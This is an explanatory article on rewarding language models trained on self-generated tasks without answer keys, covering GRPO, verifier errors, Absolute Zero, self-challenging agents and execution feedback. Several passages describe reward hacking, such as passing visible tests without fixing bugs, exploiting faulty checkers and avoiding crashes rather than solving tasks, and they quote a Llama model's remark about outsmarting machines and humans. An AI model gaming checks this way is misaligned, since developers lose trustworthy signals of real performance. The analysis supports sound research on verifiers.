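# Reward signals for generated tasks that have no answer key: program execution and self-consistency as feedback

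## Why a generated task comes without a trustworthy reward

Language models get better at mathematics and programming partly through practice. A developer gives the model a problem, lets it try several times, scores each attempt with a program, and adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the score is the reward. Scoring is simple for a textbook problem because someone has already worked out the answer. But developers also train models on problems written by a language model, which come without a checked answer. In most substitute methods, developers either run a program and base the reward on what happens, or sample many answers from the model and reward the ones that agree.

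Researchers take this trouble because answer keys are expensive. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that automatic scoring still depends on human labour, since every new task needs its own answer or test, and these are expensive to produce in expert fields. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that reliable answers from people also become harder to get as models reach or pass human experts in a specialised field. A model can write new exercises almost without end, but an exercise is no use for training until something can evaluate the attempts at it.

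An oracle is a reliable way to check whether an answer is right, such as a complete test suite, a proof checker or a reference answer (an answer known to be right). A reward based on an oracle is the true reward. A proxy reward is any computable score that a developer uses in place of the true reward. A pseudo-label is an answer that training treats as right although no oracle has confirmed it.

### Three faults in one small exercise

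Suppose a model writes this exercise: "Write a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the second largest." It adds a solution and two tests.

The exercise is ill-posed because it doesn't specify whether repeated numbers count twice, so the answer for the list 5, 5, 3 could be 5 or 3. The solution may also be wrong. For example, it might sort the list from small to large and return the second item, which is the second *smallest* number. Both tests use lists of three different numbers, where the second smallest is also the second largest, so the checker scores this wrong program as right, which is a false acceptance. If the model adds a third test that expects an error message for a list with one number, a correct program that returns nothing in that case will fail, even though the exercise doesn't specify an error message.

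All three faults turn up in practice, even after careful cleaning. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a large set of competition-style coding tasks in which models wrote the tasks, solutions and tests, and the solutions of several models were checked against each other. People who audited 150 of the tasks found that 90.0% were well defined, 87.3% had a correct stated solution, and 87.3% had correct expected outputs in the tests. Before the audit, Wu and colleagues had discarded about 36.9% of tasks because GPT-5 never passed the tests, which they took as a sign that the task was ambiguous or underspecified. That is a reasonable guess, but a wrong test or a very hard task would produce the same result. *FLAMES* (2025), a study of synthetic maths data, warns that quality filters may remove legitimate problems along with bad ones, especially when the legitimate problems are hard.

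The share of ill-posed tasks can also grow during training. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined a loop in which one model writes maths questions and another learns from them. They had GPT-5.6-Sol judge 200 questions from each of five rounds. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five, and the rest had flaws such as ambiguous definitions, missing conditions or contradictory assumptions. They also compared training on a set of 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, with training on the same set after those 507 had been repaired. Training on the repaired set ended at an average of 49.91 across seven maths benchmarks, against 46.54 for the original. Ill-posed questions can go unnoticed because a model that writes a question and its answer in one go can attach a confident answer to a flawed question. *On-Policy Self-Training*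 (2026) tries to reduce this problem by making the model solve the question again from scratch.

Human-written tests can be faulty too, not just model-written ones. Many coding tasks come from real software projects, where the model must fix a reported issue and the project's own tests score the fix. The audit in *Arctic-SWE* (2026) covered 17,861 such tasks that had already passed validation. On 5,351 of them a plausible wrong fix still earned full reward, and on 1,233 the tests required behaviour that the issue never mentioned. This happens because whoever wrote the test already had the fix and wanted to stop the old bug from coming back, not to exclude every wrong fix a model might try. Tests can also reject correct fixes, which *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found in 55% of the tasks it judged from a training collection called SWE-Gym. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026)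 repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in its benchmark.

Checkers that compare a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite rule-based maths checkers that almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of right ones on average, often over trivial differences in notation, such as "1/2" versus "0.5". Model-written tests can be much worse. In one audit of tests for code repair, 61.9% of the model-written ones were defective and rejected even the reference fix.

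### How a reward becomes an update

To see what such errors do, one has to know how the reward enters training. The most common recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each task the model samples a group of complete answers, called rollouts. Eight is a typical number. The checker gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each rollout, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the rest of the group:

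Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, r̄ is the mean reward of the group and s is its standard deviation. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A cap limits how much any single update can shift a probability, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

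If two rollouts in a group of eight pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The advantage of a passing rollout grows as passes become rarer, reaching about +2.65 when only one of the eight passes.

When all eight rewards are the same, every reward equals the mean, so the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero and the formula is undefined. Standard implementations then set the advantage to 0, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, and the task's rewards contribute nothing to the update. This happens often. If the model solves a task with probability p, a group of G rollouts is all right or all wrong with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight rollouts, that is under 1% for a task the model solves half the time and about 85% for one it solves 2% of the time. *Thompson-Sampled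 Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) reports that, on 51.4% of a pool of 37,970 maths problems, a small untrained model got all eight tries right or all eight wrong.

As Gupta and Joshi observe, GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts. Nothing in its formula depends on whether an answer is actually correct. This causes a problem on tasks the model cannot solve. With a checker that is always right, eight wrong answers all get zero reward, and the only loss is computing time. A faulty checker may accept one of the eight, which then gets the large advantage of a rare success, so the whole update for that task comes from the checker's mistake.

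Developers commonly keep only the tasks that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, because only those produce an update. This filter does not help against checker errors and may concentrate them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* found that the errors that survive the filter are the ones that carry a training signal. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two held-out benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks, while filtering the original tasks by pass rate brought no such gain.

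### False acceptance grows with difficulty

A checker that passes one in ten wrong answers is tolerable only if the model is right often enough.

Suppose the checker passes every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, and the model makes 1,000 attempts. If 20% of its attempts are right, the checker accepts 200 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so 71% of the accepted attempts are right. If the tasks are harder and only 2% of attempts are right, the same checker, with the same error rates, accepts 20 right answers and 98 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the accepted attempts are right.

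Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, give the general formula, which is an application of Bayes' theorem. If α is the model's success rate and ε the share of wrong answers that the checker passes, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

and it climbs towards 1 as α falls towards 0. Both the formula and the example assume that no right answer fails. If the checker also turned away half of the right answers, the 17% would drop to about 9%.

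Sampling more answers until one passes does not solve this problem. According to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), as the number of attempts grows, the chance that the accepted answer is right approaches the checker's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct). In the harder case above, that limit is 17%, which is better than the model's unaided 2% but still means that five out of six accepted answers are wrong.

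Rao and colleagues checked the pattern by hand. They took maths answers that had matched the reference and grouped them by how many attempts the model had needed to produce a mix of passes and failures. Three mathematicians with doctorates then reviewed 100 answers from each group, without knowing which group an answer came from. They rejected 28% of the answers where two attempts had been enough, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. The rejection rate rose with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. These rates are higher than the share of wrong final answers because they include right answers reached by unsound reasoning.

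The amount of harm depends on the kind of error. If the checker errs at random, a right answer still gets a higher reward on average than a wrong one, so training still favors right answers. The studies that Gupta and Joshi collected mostly support this. Random errors slow learning, while errors that the model can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one controlled arithmetic experiment, a checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean reward.

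Worse, a developer who watches only the reward may not notice a problem. Suppose the checker accepts 40% of attempts early in training and 60% later, while the share of accepted attempts that are wrong grows from 10% to 50%. Average reward rises by half, but correct answers fall from 36% of all attempts to 30%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when this happens and proves that the training record alone cannot reveal it. If two training runs differ only in which accepted answers are correct, the checker gives the same scores in both. Training then proceeds identically and leaves the same record, so no monitor that reads only that record can distinguish them. Detecting the problem requires new information about correctness, such as an audit of some accepted answers, rather than more data from the same checker.

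### Signals from outside the model and from inside it

Because of that result, the most important thing to know about a reward is where it comes from. He and colleagues divide rewards that need no human answer key into external and intrinsic ones. An external reward comes from something that works independently of the model, such as an interpreter that runs a program, a proof checker, or a simulator that shows whether a plan reached its goal. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* that these checks are deterministic and do not change with the model, whereas a learned evaluator can drift.

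An inside signal comes from the model's own outputs. It may be confidence, the probability the model assigns to the words it produces, or self-consistency, the agreement among several answers the model samples for the same task. A developer can turn self-consistency into a reward by treating the most common answer as a pseudo-label. Inside signals are easy to obtain and work for any task whose answers a program can compare. They rely on the assumption that a confident or popular answer is usually right, and often it is. But if the model habitually sorts lists in the wrong order, all eight rollouts will return the second smallest number instead of the second largest, and the vote will be unanimous. *Learning What to Practice* (2026), whose own method relies on such votes, acknowledges that a shared error can pass its filter with strong agreement.

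Agreement among answers doesn't help much in detecting ill-posed questions either. Li and colleagues studied a question-writing loop that kept only questions on which 30% to 80% of the answers agreed, to select problems of medium difficulty. In the fifth round, this filter lowered the share of valid questions from 39.5% to 27.64%, plausibly because ambiguous questions split the answers just as hard ones do.

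Outside signals are also limited, because they check something narrower than whether an answer solves the intended problem. An interpreter can show what a function returns for the list 5, 5, 3, but not whether the exercise meant 5 or 3 by "second largest". A proof checker such as Lean can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but Gupta and Joshi note that the statement may still fail to capture the intended problem. Many rewards also mix outside signals with the model's own. When a model writes a test, running the program gives outside evidence, but the developer compares the result with an expected output that the model guessed. Absolute Zero, a 2025 training method, removes that guess by having the interpreter compute the expected output.

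## Building tasks around programs whose output can be computed

The exercise about the second largest number went wrong because the model wrote a question first and then had to guess the answer. A developer can instead have the model write a program and an input, and run the program on that input in an interpreter to get the answer. The question is then "What does this program return for this input?", which has one right answer even if nobody knew it beforehand.

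With this reversal, a mistaken program does no harm. The exercise's faulty solution returns the second smallest number, but "What does it return for the list 5, 5, 3?" is still a sound question, and the answer is 5.

### How Absolute Zero makes and checks a task

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a complete training method. One language model plays both the proposer, which writes tasks, and the solver, which answers them. Each task comes from a triplet: a program p, an input i and the program's output o = p(i). The solver sees part of the triplet and has to supply the rest, which gives three types of task.

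| Task | The solver sees | The solver supplies | The answer passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output (deduction) | the program and an input | an output | it equals the output of the actual run |
| Find an input (abduction) | the program and an output | an input | the program returns the given output for it |
| Infer the program (induction) | half of a set of input–output pairs and a short description | a program | it returns the right outputs, including for the hidden pairs |

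Training starts from one trivial triplet, whose program returns its input unchanged. The model first builds a stock of triplets, which grows throughout training. To make an output or input task, the proposer sees six triplets from the stock and has to write a program and an input that differ from them. To make a program task, the proposer gets an existing program and writes new inputs and a description for it. The solver needs the description because infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples.

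Every proposal then has to pass three filters. The program must run without an error and return something. It must not use any forbidden module, such as those that start other processes, produce random numbers or read the clock. It must also be deterministic, always returning the same output for the same input. No finite number of runs can prove this, so Zhao and colleagues required only that two runs give equal results. Two runs are a weak test on their own, because a program that returned a second value one time in ten would pass with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, but the ban on random numbers removes most such programs.

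The interpreter checks an answer by comparing values instead of text. It treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal, as well as two sets that list the same items in a different order. This avoids rejecting correct answers over differences in notation, as many maths checkers do.

The solver's reward is 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the correct format and −1 for a badly formatted one. The proposer's reward depends on how hard the solver finds the task. Zhao and colleagues compare each reward with the average for the same role and task type, keeping a separate average for each of the six combinations, whereas GRPO compares it with the rewards of other rollouts for the same task.

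### One program as three tasks

Suppose the proposer writes this program:

```
def f(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))[-2]
```

The "second largest" number in [5, 5, 3] could mean 5 or 3. A program that removes repeated numbers, sorts the rest from smallest to largest and returns the second from the end gives a single answer, 3, when the interpreter runs it.

In an output task, the solver sees the program and the input [5, 5, 3] and has to work out the result without running anything. The only correct answer is 3. A solver that overlooks that the program removes repeated numbers will answer 5 and fail.

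In the input task, the solver gets the program and the output 3, and has to find a list that produces that output. The answer [3, 9] is correct even though the proposer wrote a different list, because the program returns 3 for it. The interpreter runs the solver's input instead of comparing it with the proposer's because many inputs can produce the same output, and a comparison would reject nearly all of them. The answer [3] fails because the program crashes on a list with only one number.

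In a program task, suppose the proposer supplies four inputs and the interpreter computes their outputs. The solver is shown that [1, 2, 3] gives 2 and [8, 4, 6] gives 6. The hidden pairs are [5, 5, 3], which gives 3, and [7, 7, 2, 6], which gives 6. A solver that returns the second *smallest* number gets both visible pairs right, since each list has three different numbers, but it fails on [5, 5, 3] by returning 5. Hidden pairs also catch a program that only memorises the visible examples. They work only if the proposer chose inputs that distinguish right programs from wrong ones, and no filter checks for that.

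Checking answers by running the program can stay reliable when the tasks get hard. In an input task, finding an input that leads to a given output may take a long search, while running the program to check that input may take a fraction of a second. He et al. see promise in such asymmetries between producing an answer and checking it, because the check doesn't depend on how confident the model is.

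### What the training achieved

Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open coding models, and tested them on three coding and six maths benchmarks. The overall score below is the mean of the coding and maths averages.

| Model | Coding | Maths | Overall | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
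| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |

The larger Qwen models gained more, and most of the gain was in maths, although the training contained no maths problems apart from any the programs happened to compute. Models of similar size that other groups trained on human-written coding tasks gained an average of only 0.65 points in maths. The trained 7B coder model also scored 1.8 points higher overall than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems.

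Some of the maths gain probably comes from bringing out ability that the models already had. Before training, the 14B coder model scored lower in maths than the 7B one, which suggests that its starting score understated what it could do. Results for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also suggest this. Absolute Zero raised its overall score from 39.8 to 46.8 without using any outside examples, which is impressive, but Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, trained on over a million examples, already scores 46.7. Some scores fell, including that of the general-purpose 14B model on HumanEval+, a set of short coding problems, which dropped from 78.0 to 70.7.

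All three task types seem to matter. When Zhao and colleagues trained the general-purpose 7B model on all three, it scored 38.4 in maths. It scored 33.3 when they left out the program tasks and 32.0 when they used only output tasks.

The Llama model gained less from this training than from another group's training on human-written maths problems, which added 4.5 points. While devising a new program, it also wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such training still needs human oversight. The passage is a little less alarming in context, because the proposer's instructions call for a puzzle that will challenge a "test subject", and the model may have been elaborating on its assignment. A single passage is also weak evidence of what a model is aiming for. More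 generally, the interpreter runs only the finished program, so none of the filters would have caught sinister reasoning behind it.

The solver can be rewarded for a correct answer even when its reasoning is wrong. In one published example, the Llama model had to predict the output of a program that checks whether a text starts with the word "code". It gave a variable the value "codecandide", which appears nowhere in the program, and its later reasoning was confused, but it still correctly answered "False". This will often happen when a program can return only "True" or "False".

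### How much the check itself contributes

None of these experiments measures how much the interpreter's check matters, because every version of the training used it. An earlier study does. Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, had models write programming puzzles. A puzzle is a short program f that tests a proposed answer. A solution is a program g whose output makes the test return True:

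f(g(x), x) = True

where x stands for any inputs that the puzzle supplies. In one puzzle written by a model, f tests whether a number plus 50,000 equals 174,653. The solution g returns 174,653 − 50,000.

A puzzle resembles an Absolute Zero input task whose required output is always True. The main difference is that a new puzzle may have no solution. An Absolute Zero input task has at least one right answer, because the proposer supplies an input and the interpreter computes the output from it.

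Haluptzok and colleagues gave a model a sample of human-written puzzles and had it write new ones. They removed duplicates, puzzles with invalid code and puzzles with trivial answers. For example, they dropped a puzzle that asked for a whole number if any number from −10 to 100 solved it. About half of the puzzles failed these filters. The model then made 128 attempts at each remaining puzzle, and an interpreter ran each attempt with a one-second limit. The researchers kept up to eight correct solutions per puzzle, preferring the shortest, and trained the model to reproduce them. This method imitates correct examples and involves no reinforcement learning, but the interpreter still provides the feedback, as it would in reinforcement learning.

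Each model had 100 attempts at each of 228 puzzles written by people, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt worked. GPT-Neo 2.7B, a small open model, solved 7.5% of them before training and 20.6% after training on a million pairs of its own puzzles and solutions.

To isolate the effect of the check, they used Codex, a stronger code model from OpenAI, to produce two more sets of a million pairs, one in which the interpreter had confirmed every solution and one left unchecked. GPT-Neo reached 38.2% after training on the confirmed set and 21.5% after training on the unchecked one. Even the unchecked set helped a good deal, perhaps because the model could learn the format and common techniques without every solution being right.

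Performance also depended on which model wrote the puzzles. The same GPT-Neo model reached only 15.4% when a much smaller model had written them, even though the interpreter had confirmed those solutions too. Haluptzok and colleagues found that larger models wrote more varied puzzles, which they suggest may explain the gap. They stopped after two rounds of writing puzzles and training because the second round brought only a small improvement for its cost.

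### Tasks that come with their own checker

Many useful tasks don't ask for the output of a program. For example, a customer may want to exchange a water bottle and cancel another order. The result is a change in the shop's database, and a checker has to decide whether it is the change the customer wanted. A model can write the checker along with the task, but the checker may be wrong, so the developer needs a way to test it before using it as a reward.

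Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, do this by requiring four parts for every task:

- an instruction in words
- a checking function, which inspects the answer or the database
- an example solution
- three failure cases, which are attempts that ought to fail

The model first explores the setting with its tools, for example by looking up a customer's real orders. It then writes the four parts of the task. An automatic test resets the database and accepts the task only if all the code runs, the example solution passes the checking function, and every failure case fails it. If the test finds a problem, the model gets the error message and can revise the task. Good failure cases are near misses, such as exchanging the right bottle but charging the wrong credit card.

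Zhou and colleagues measured what each requirement catches by having Llama 3.1 8B write tasks for an online shop under increasingly strict rules. The model then attempted 50 of the accepted tasks from each version of the rules, and one of the researchers read the attempts and judged whether the reward was deserved.

| Requirement | Share of tasks accepted | What the reader found |
|---|---|---|
| The checking function runs | 47.7% | many impossible tasks, such as returning an order that doesn't exist |
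| The example solution also passes | 9.5% | far fewer impossible tasks, but more checkers that accept wrong answers |
| The failure cases also fail | 5.2% | no wrong answers accepted, but some instructions still incomplete |

The stricter rule raised the share of checkers that accept wrong answers, because a checker that accepts everything also accepts the example solution, however bad that solution is. Suppose that 5 of 100 checkers accept everything, and that only 15% of the other 95 example solutions pass. About 14 sound tasks survive alongside all 5 faulty ones, so the share of faulty checkers rises from 5% to 26%. The failure cases then remove these checkers, because they accept the failures too.

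The last row needs some caution because finding no wrongly accepted answers in 50 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of several percent. The same model also writes both the checker and the failure cases, so it can overlook the same mistake in both. But the test takes little effort, and human-made tasks would benefit from it too. In the airline part of TauBench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, Zhou and colleagues found that an agent could pass 40% of the tasks by doing nothing.

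Training on the accepted tasks raised Llama 3.1 8B's average success rate across four settings from 12.0% to 23.5%. The model had produced all of the tasks and attempts itself. An earlier method, in which the same model writes the instructions and judges whether an attempt succeeded, reached only 12.9%. This comparison doesn't isolate the checker's effect, because the earlier method also skips the exploration and so produces vaguer tasks. Zhou and colleagues compared hand-inspected tasks with generated ones in only one setting, where training on 800 tasks they had inspected worked better than training on 800 generated tasks.

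Because so few of weak models' tasks pass the strict test, those that do tend to resemble each other. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by the length of the example solution and found that the test narrowed the range of difficulty for the 8B model but left it about the same for a 70B model.

Software repair can also generate a task along with its checker. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one role plants a bug in existing software and the other tries to fix it. The only reward comes from unit tests, small programs that check whether parts of the software behave as expected. The solver can see these tests in its task description, so it could learn to pass them without fixing the bug. The paper reports no sign of this but suggests hiding some tests in future, much as Absolute Zero hides half the examples in its program tasks.

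### When a run gives a score but nobody knows the best answer

So far, every answer has been either right or wrong, but in many practical problems some answers are better than others and nobody knows the best one. For example, a delivery company may want the shortest route through 200 towns. A checker can easily confirm that a route visits every town once and add up its length, even if finding the shortest route is impractical.

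In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) train models on problems of this kind with a method called RiVER. They use 12 tasks from AtCoder Heuristic Contests, programming competitions in which the highest score wins. People wrote these tasks, but the method would apply equally to generated tasks with a sound scoring program. For each task, the model writes 16 programs, which are all run on the same ten test cases. Each valid run produces a score.

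Scores are less likely than right-or-wrong rewards to give every program in a group the same reward, which leaves GRPO with no training signal from that group. If value z comes up with probability p_z, the chance that all G programs get the same reward is the sum of p_zᴳ over all values. For eight programs, that chance is 0.00001% with ten equally likely values and about 0.8% with two.

But using the average raw score as the reward causes two problems, one of which Lin and colleagues call scale dominance. Suppose program A scores 60 on each of nine small test cases and program B scores 40, while on one large case A scores 9,000 and B scores 10,000. A is better on nine of the ten cases, but training favours B because the large case's bigger numbers dominate the averages, which are 954 for A and 1,036 for B.

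The other problem, frequency dominance, arises because GRPO gives an advantage to each program separately. If the model finds an excellent program once and writes ten versions of a merely decent one, the ten versions can have more influence on the update together. In symbols, this happens when

n · A_common > A_best

where n is the number of common programs, A_common is their average advantage and A_best is the advantage of the best program. With advantages of 0.3 and 1.5, for instance, ten common programs have a combined weight of 3, twice that of the best one. The model then learns mostly to repeat what it already does.

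RiVER replaces raw scores with ranks. On each test case, it ranks the G programs from best to worst and gives each one a reward:

- −1 if the program crashes, runs out of time or gives an invalid answer
- 1 if it ranks first
- otherwise (G − 1 − r)/(G − 3), limited to the range from 0 to 1, minus 0.5, where r is the rank

With 16 programs, second place earns 0.5, third place about 0.42 and the last two places −0.5. Tied programs each get the average of their ranks, so two programs tied for first each have rank 1.5 and earn only 0.5. RiVER then averages the rewards over the ten test cases and uses the result directly as the advantage.

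Ranking solves the scale problem, because the size of the scores no longer matters, but it only reduces the frequency problem. If one program wins every test case and ten equally good ones share places 2 to 11, each of the ten earns about 0.15, so their combined weight is still about one and a half times the winner's.

Lin and colleagues tried RiVER on two open models. It raised Qwen3-8B's rating on ALE-Bench, a benchmark of similar contest problems, from 845 to 987. It also improved the model's results on ordinary coding problems with right and wrong answers, by 2.2 points on each of two versions of the benchmark LiveCodeBench and by 2.9 points on problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. These gains are modest, but notable for training on 12 tasks with no known solutions. Training on raw scores raised the contest rating to 903 and left the results on ordinary problems almost unchanged.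 Plain ranking, with evenly spaced rewards and no bonus for the winner, raised the rating to 960 and also brought no consistent gain on ordinary problems.

From this, Lin and colleagues conclude that skills carry over to ordinary coding only when the reward has the right shape. Their results for the other model, GLM-Z1-9B, support this less clearly, because training on raw scores also improved all three ordinary benchmarks, by about 1.9 points on average, compared with 3.5 for RiVER. The shape of the reward seems to affect how much carries over, but skills can carry over even when the model is trained on raw scores.

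### What running a program cannot settle

Running a program shows what it does but doesn't check whether a description of it is accurate. Absolute Zero's program tasks include a description in words, and no filter checks it. Suppose the proposer picks a program that returns the second smallest number in a list and describes it as "returns the second largest". The interpreter computes the outputs correctly, so the task enters training. A solver that follows the description fails on most lists, but it can pass by ignoring the description and fitting the examples. Enough such tasks would teach a model to rely less on instructions.

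Zhou and colleagues found a related fault in tasks with incomplete instructions. One task asked the agent to return "one of my latest orders" without specifying which. The checking function expected a particular order, the example solution returned that order, and the failure cases failed as they should. The code was consistent, but an agent could do exactly what the customer asked and get no reward. Zhou and colleagues leave this as an open problem because detecting it requires understanding the instruction.

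Haluptzok and colleagues avoid the difficulty by stating their puzzles entirely in code. This limits what a puzzle can be about, since many problems are hard to express as a short test. They also expect that training on puzzles alone would make a model worse at understanding ordinary language.

Running a program also doesn't show whether a task is worth learning. Haluptzok and colleagues point out that a model could write trillions of correct addition problems that would be useless for anything but arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to make tasks harder by having the proposer build new programs out of old ones. The proposer often wrote a program that just called an old one and returned its result. These programs passed every filter but added no difficulty.

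Even from a varied set of valid tasks, a model may learn something narrower than a developer hopes. Zhou and colleagues found that their model had mostly learned habits that suited one setting, such as asking customers for their email address and postcode before looking up an account. Training one model on the tasks from all four settings gave an average success rate of 23.0%, slightly below the 23.5% from training a separate model for each.

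## Error messages, outputs and intermediate states as feedback

So far, the interpreter has mostly decided whether an answer passes. A run reveals much more than that. A developer can show the rest to the model so that it can fix its program, or turn it into a finer reward. Take the faulty solution to the exercise about the second largest number, written out in full:

```
def second_largest(xs):
    ys = sorted(set(xs))
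    return ys[1]
```

For the list 9, 2, 5, 7, it returns the second smallest number, 5, instead of 7.

A finished run shows little more than that the program didn't crash on that particular input, since a faulty program can also finish. A timeout is hard to interpret too, because the program might just be slow or might never finish.

If the program crashes, the interpreter prints an error message with the type of error and the line where it happened. For a list with only one number, the message would be "list index out of range" at the last line. This helps a great deal with repairs, but the mistake may be in a much earlier line. A crash also doesn't prove the program is wrong. The exercise never specified what should happen with a single number, and crashes can come from a bad input or a missing library.

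The output shows what the program computed. Some outputs are suspicious even without an answer key, such as a word where a number belongs. But if the program returns 5 for the list 9, 2, 5, 7, the output is plausible, and only someone who knows the right answer can reject it.

The fullest record is the execution trace, which lists every line that ran and the variables' values after each one. Here it shows that `ys` became [2, 5, 7, 9] and that the program then picked the item at position 1, which is the second item because Python counts from 0. Someone who knows the task can see that the list is correct but the position is wrong.

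Execution feedback can range from the fact that a program finished to a full trace of its run. More detailed feedback gives more information about what the program did, but none about what it was supposed to do. The task has to provide that information, for example through a sample input with its correct output.

### Revising a program after a failed run

*SelfEvolve* (Jiang, Wang and Wang, 2023) showed how far a model can get with error messages and a few such samples. It prompts an existing model, mainly ChatGPT, without changing its weights, so a correction on one problem has no effect on the next. It uses error messages and outputs rather than execution traces. A Python error message includes a "traceback", but this lists only the calls that led to the crash, not the values of the variables.

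The method has four steps:

1. The model writes down background knowledge. For a data-science problem, it drafts a solution, lists the library functions in the draft and writes documentation for them from memory. For an ordinary coding problem, it describes an algorithm in words.
2. The model writes a program with this knowledge in its prompt.
3. An interpreter runs the program, using examples from the problem statement where there are any.
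4. If the run fails, the model sees its program and the error message, and revises the program. If an example gives the wrong output, the prompt states both the expected output and the actual one.

The last two steps repeat until the program runs without an error or the model has used up a fixed number of rounds. In one problem, the program had to convert some data and store the average in a variable. In its first attempt, ChatGPT never computed the average, but it fixed this after seeing the error message.

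Jiang and colleagues tested the method on DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science problems, and on the 164 problems of HumanEval. They compared it with Self-Debugging, an earlier prompting method that also revises programs after running them but has no background-knowledge step. The table gives the percentage of problems that each method solved with a single final program.

| Method | DS-1000 | HumanEval |
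|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 49.3 | 66.46 |
| With self-written knowledge only | 50.6 | 70.73 |
| Self-Debugging | 53.0 | 73.78 |
| SelfEvolve (knowledge and revision) | 57.1 | 78.05 |

On DS-1000, the knowledge alone added 1.3 points over ChatGPT, and revision added another 6.5, even though the revision prompts for these problems contained error messages but no expected outputs. The error messages probably helped because mistakes with data-science libraries often cause a crash. Knowledge and revision also seem to help each other, since the full method's gain of 7.8 points is larger than the gains from knowledge alone (1.3) and Self-Debugging (3.7) combined.

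On HumanEval, where the prompts could include expected outputs, the full method gained 11.59 points, or 19 problems, but it solved only seven more problems than Self-Debugging. Jiang and colleagues used the simplest variant of Self-Debugging, which leaves out the original method's worked examples, so the comparison may understate what Self-Debugging can do.

Most of the gain on HumanEval came from the first round of revision, while results on DS-1000 kept improving until the third. Stronger models benefited too. GPT-4 solved 84.76% of HumanEval with self-written knowledge alone and 89.02% with revision added.

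The original Self-Debugging experiments, in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023), give some idea of how much expected outputs help. The model is given the result of running its code and explains the code in words. This improved accuracy by 2–3% on a set of database queries with no tests, and by up to 12% on two other benchmarks where the model could see test results. The tasks differ, so the tests may not account for the whole gap.

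The weakness of such methods is that they revise a program only when something visibly goes wrong. If the exercise's only example were the list 1, 2, 3, the faulty program would return the expected 2 and SelfEvolve would not revise it. SelfEvolve takes its examples from human-written problem statements. In a generated task, the example itself may be wrong, and the revision prompt would then push the model to break a correct program.

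### Turning the result of a run into a reward

Researchers had used this kind of feedback for training even before SelfEvolve. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, gave each program that a model wrote one of four rewards:

- −1.0 if it did not compile
- −0.6 if it crashed when run on the tests
- −0.3 if it ran but failed at least one test
- +1.0 if it passed every test

This scale lets the model learn at least to write programs that run, even from problems it can't yet solve. This mattered in 2022, when the CodeRL model solved only a little over 2% of the problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises that includes hard competition problems, with one attempt at each.

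The model may learn to avoid crashes instead of solving problems. This effect would be especially strong under GRPO, a later algorithm that divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight programs crash and the other four run but fail a test, the average reward is −0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the programs that run get an advantage of +1 and those that crash get −1. If four programs fail a test and four pass all tests, the advantages are again +1 and −1. GRPO would therefore push the model as strongly towards a wrong program that runs as towards a correct one. The model could easily turn crashes into wrong answers by writing programs that catch every error and return nothing. Le and colleagues used a different algorithm, which compares each program with a baseline program for the same problem, so the size of the reward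 still counted.

For generated tasks, the more basic problem is that assigning the highest rewards on the scale requires reliable tests. Without tests, a developer can still detect compile errors and crashes, but would have to give every program that runs the same reward.

Le and colleagues also wanted feedback on parts of a program. They trained a second model, the critic, to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have, and used its internal estimates to weight individual pieces of the program's text. However, these weights are a trained model's predictions and don't come from running the program.

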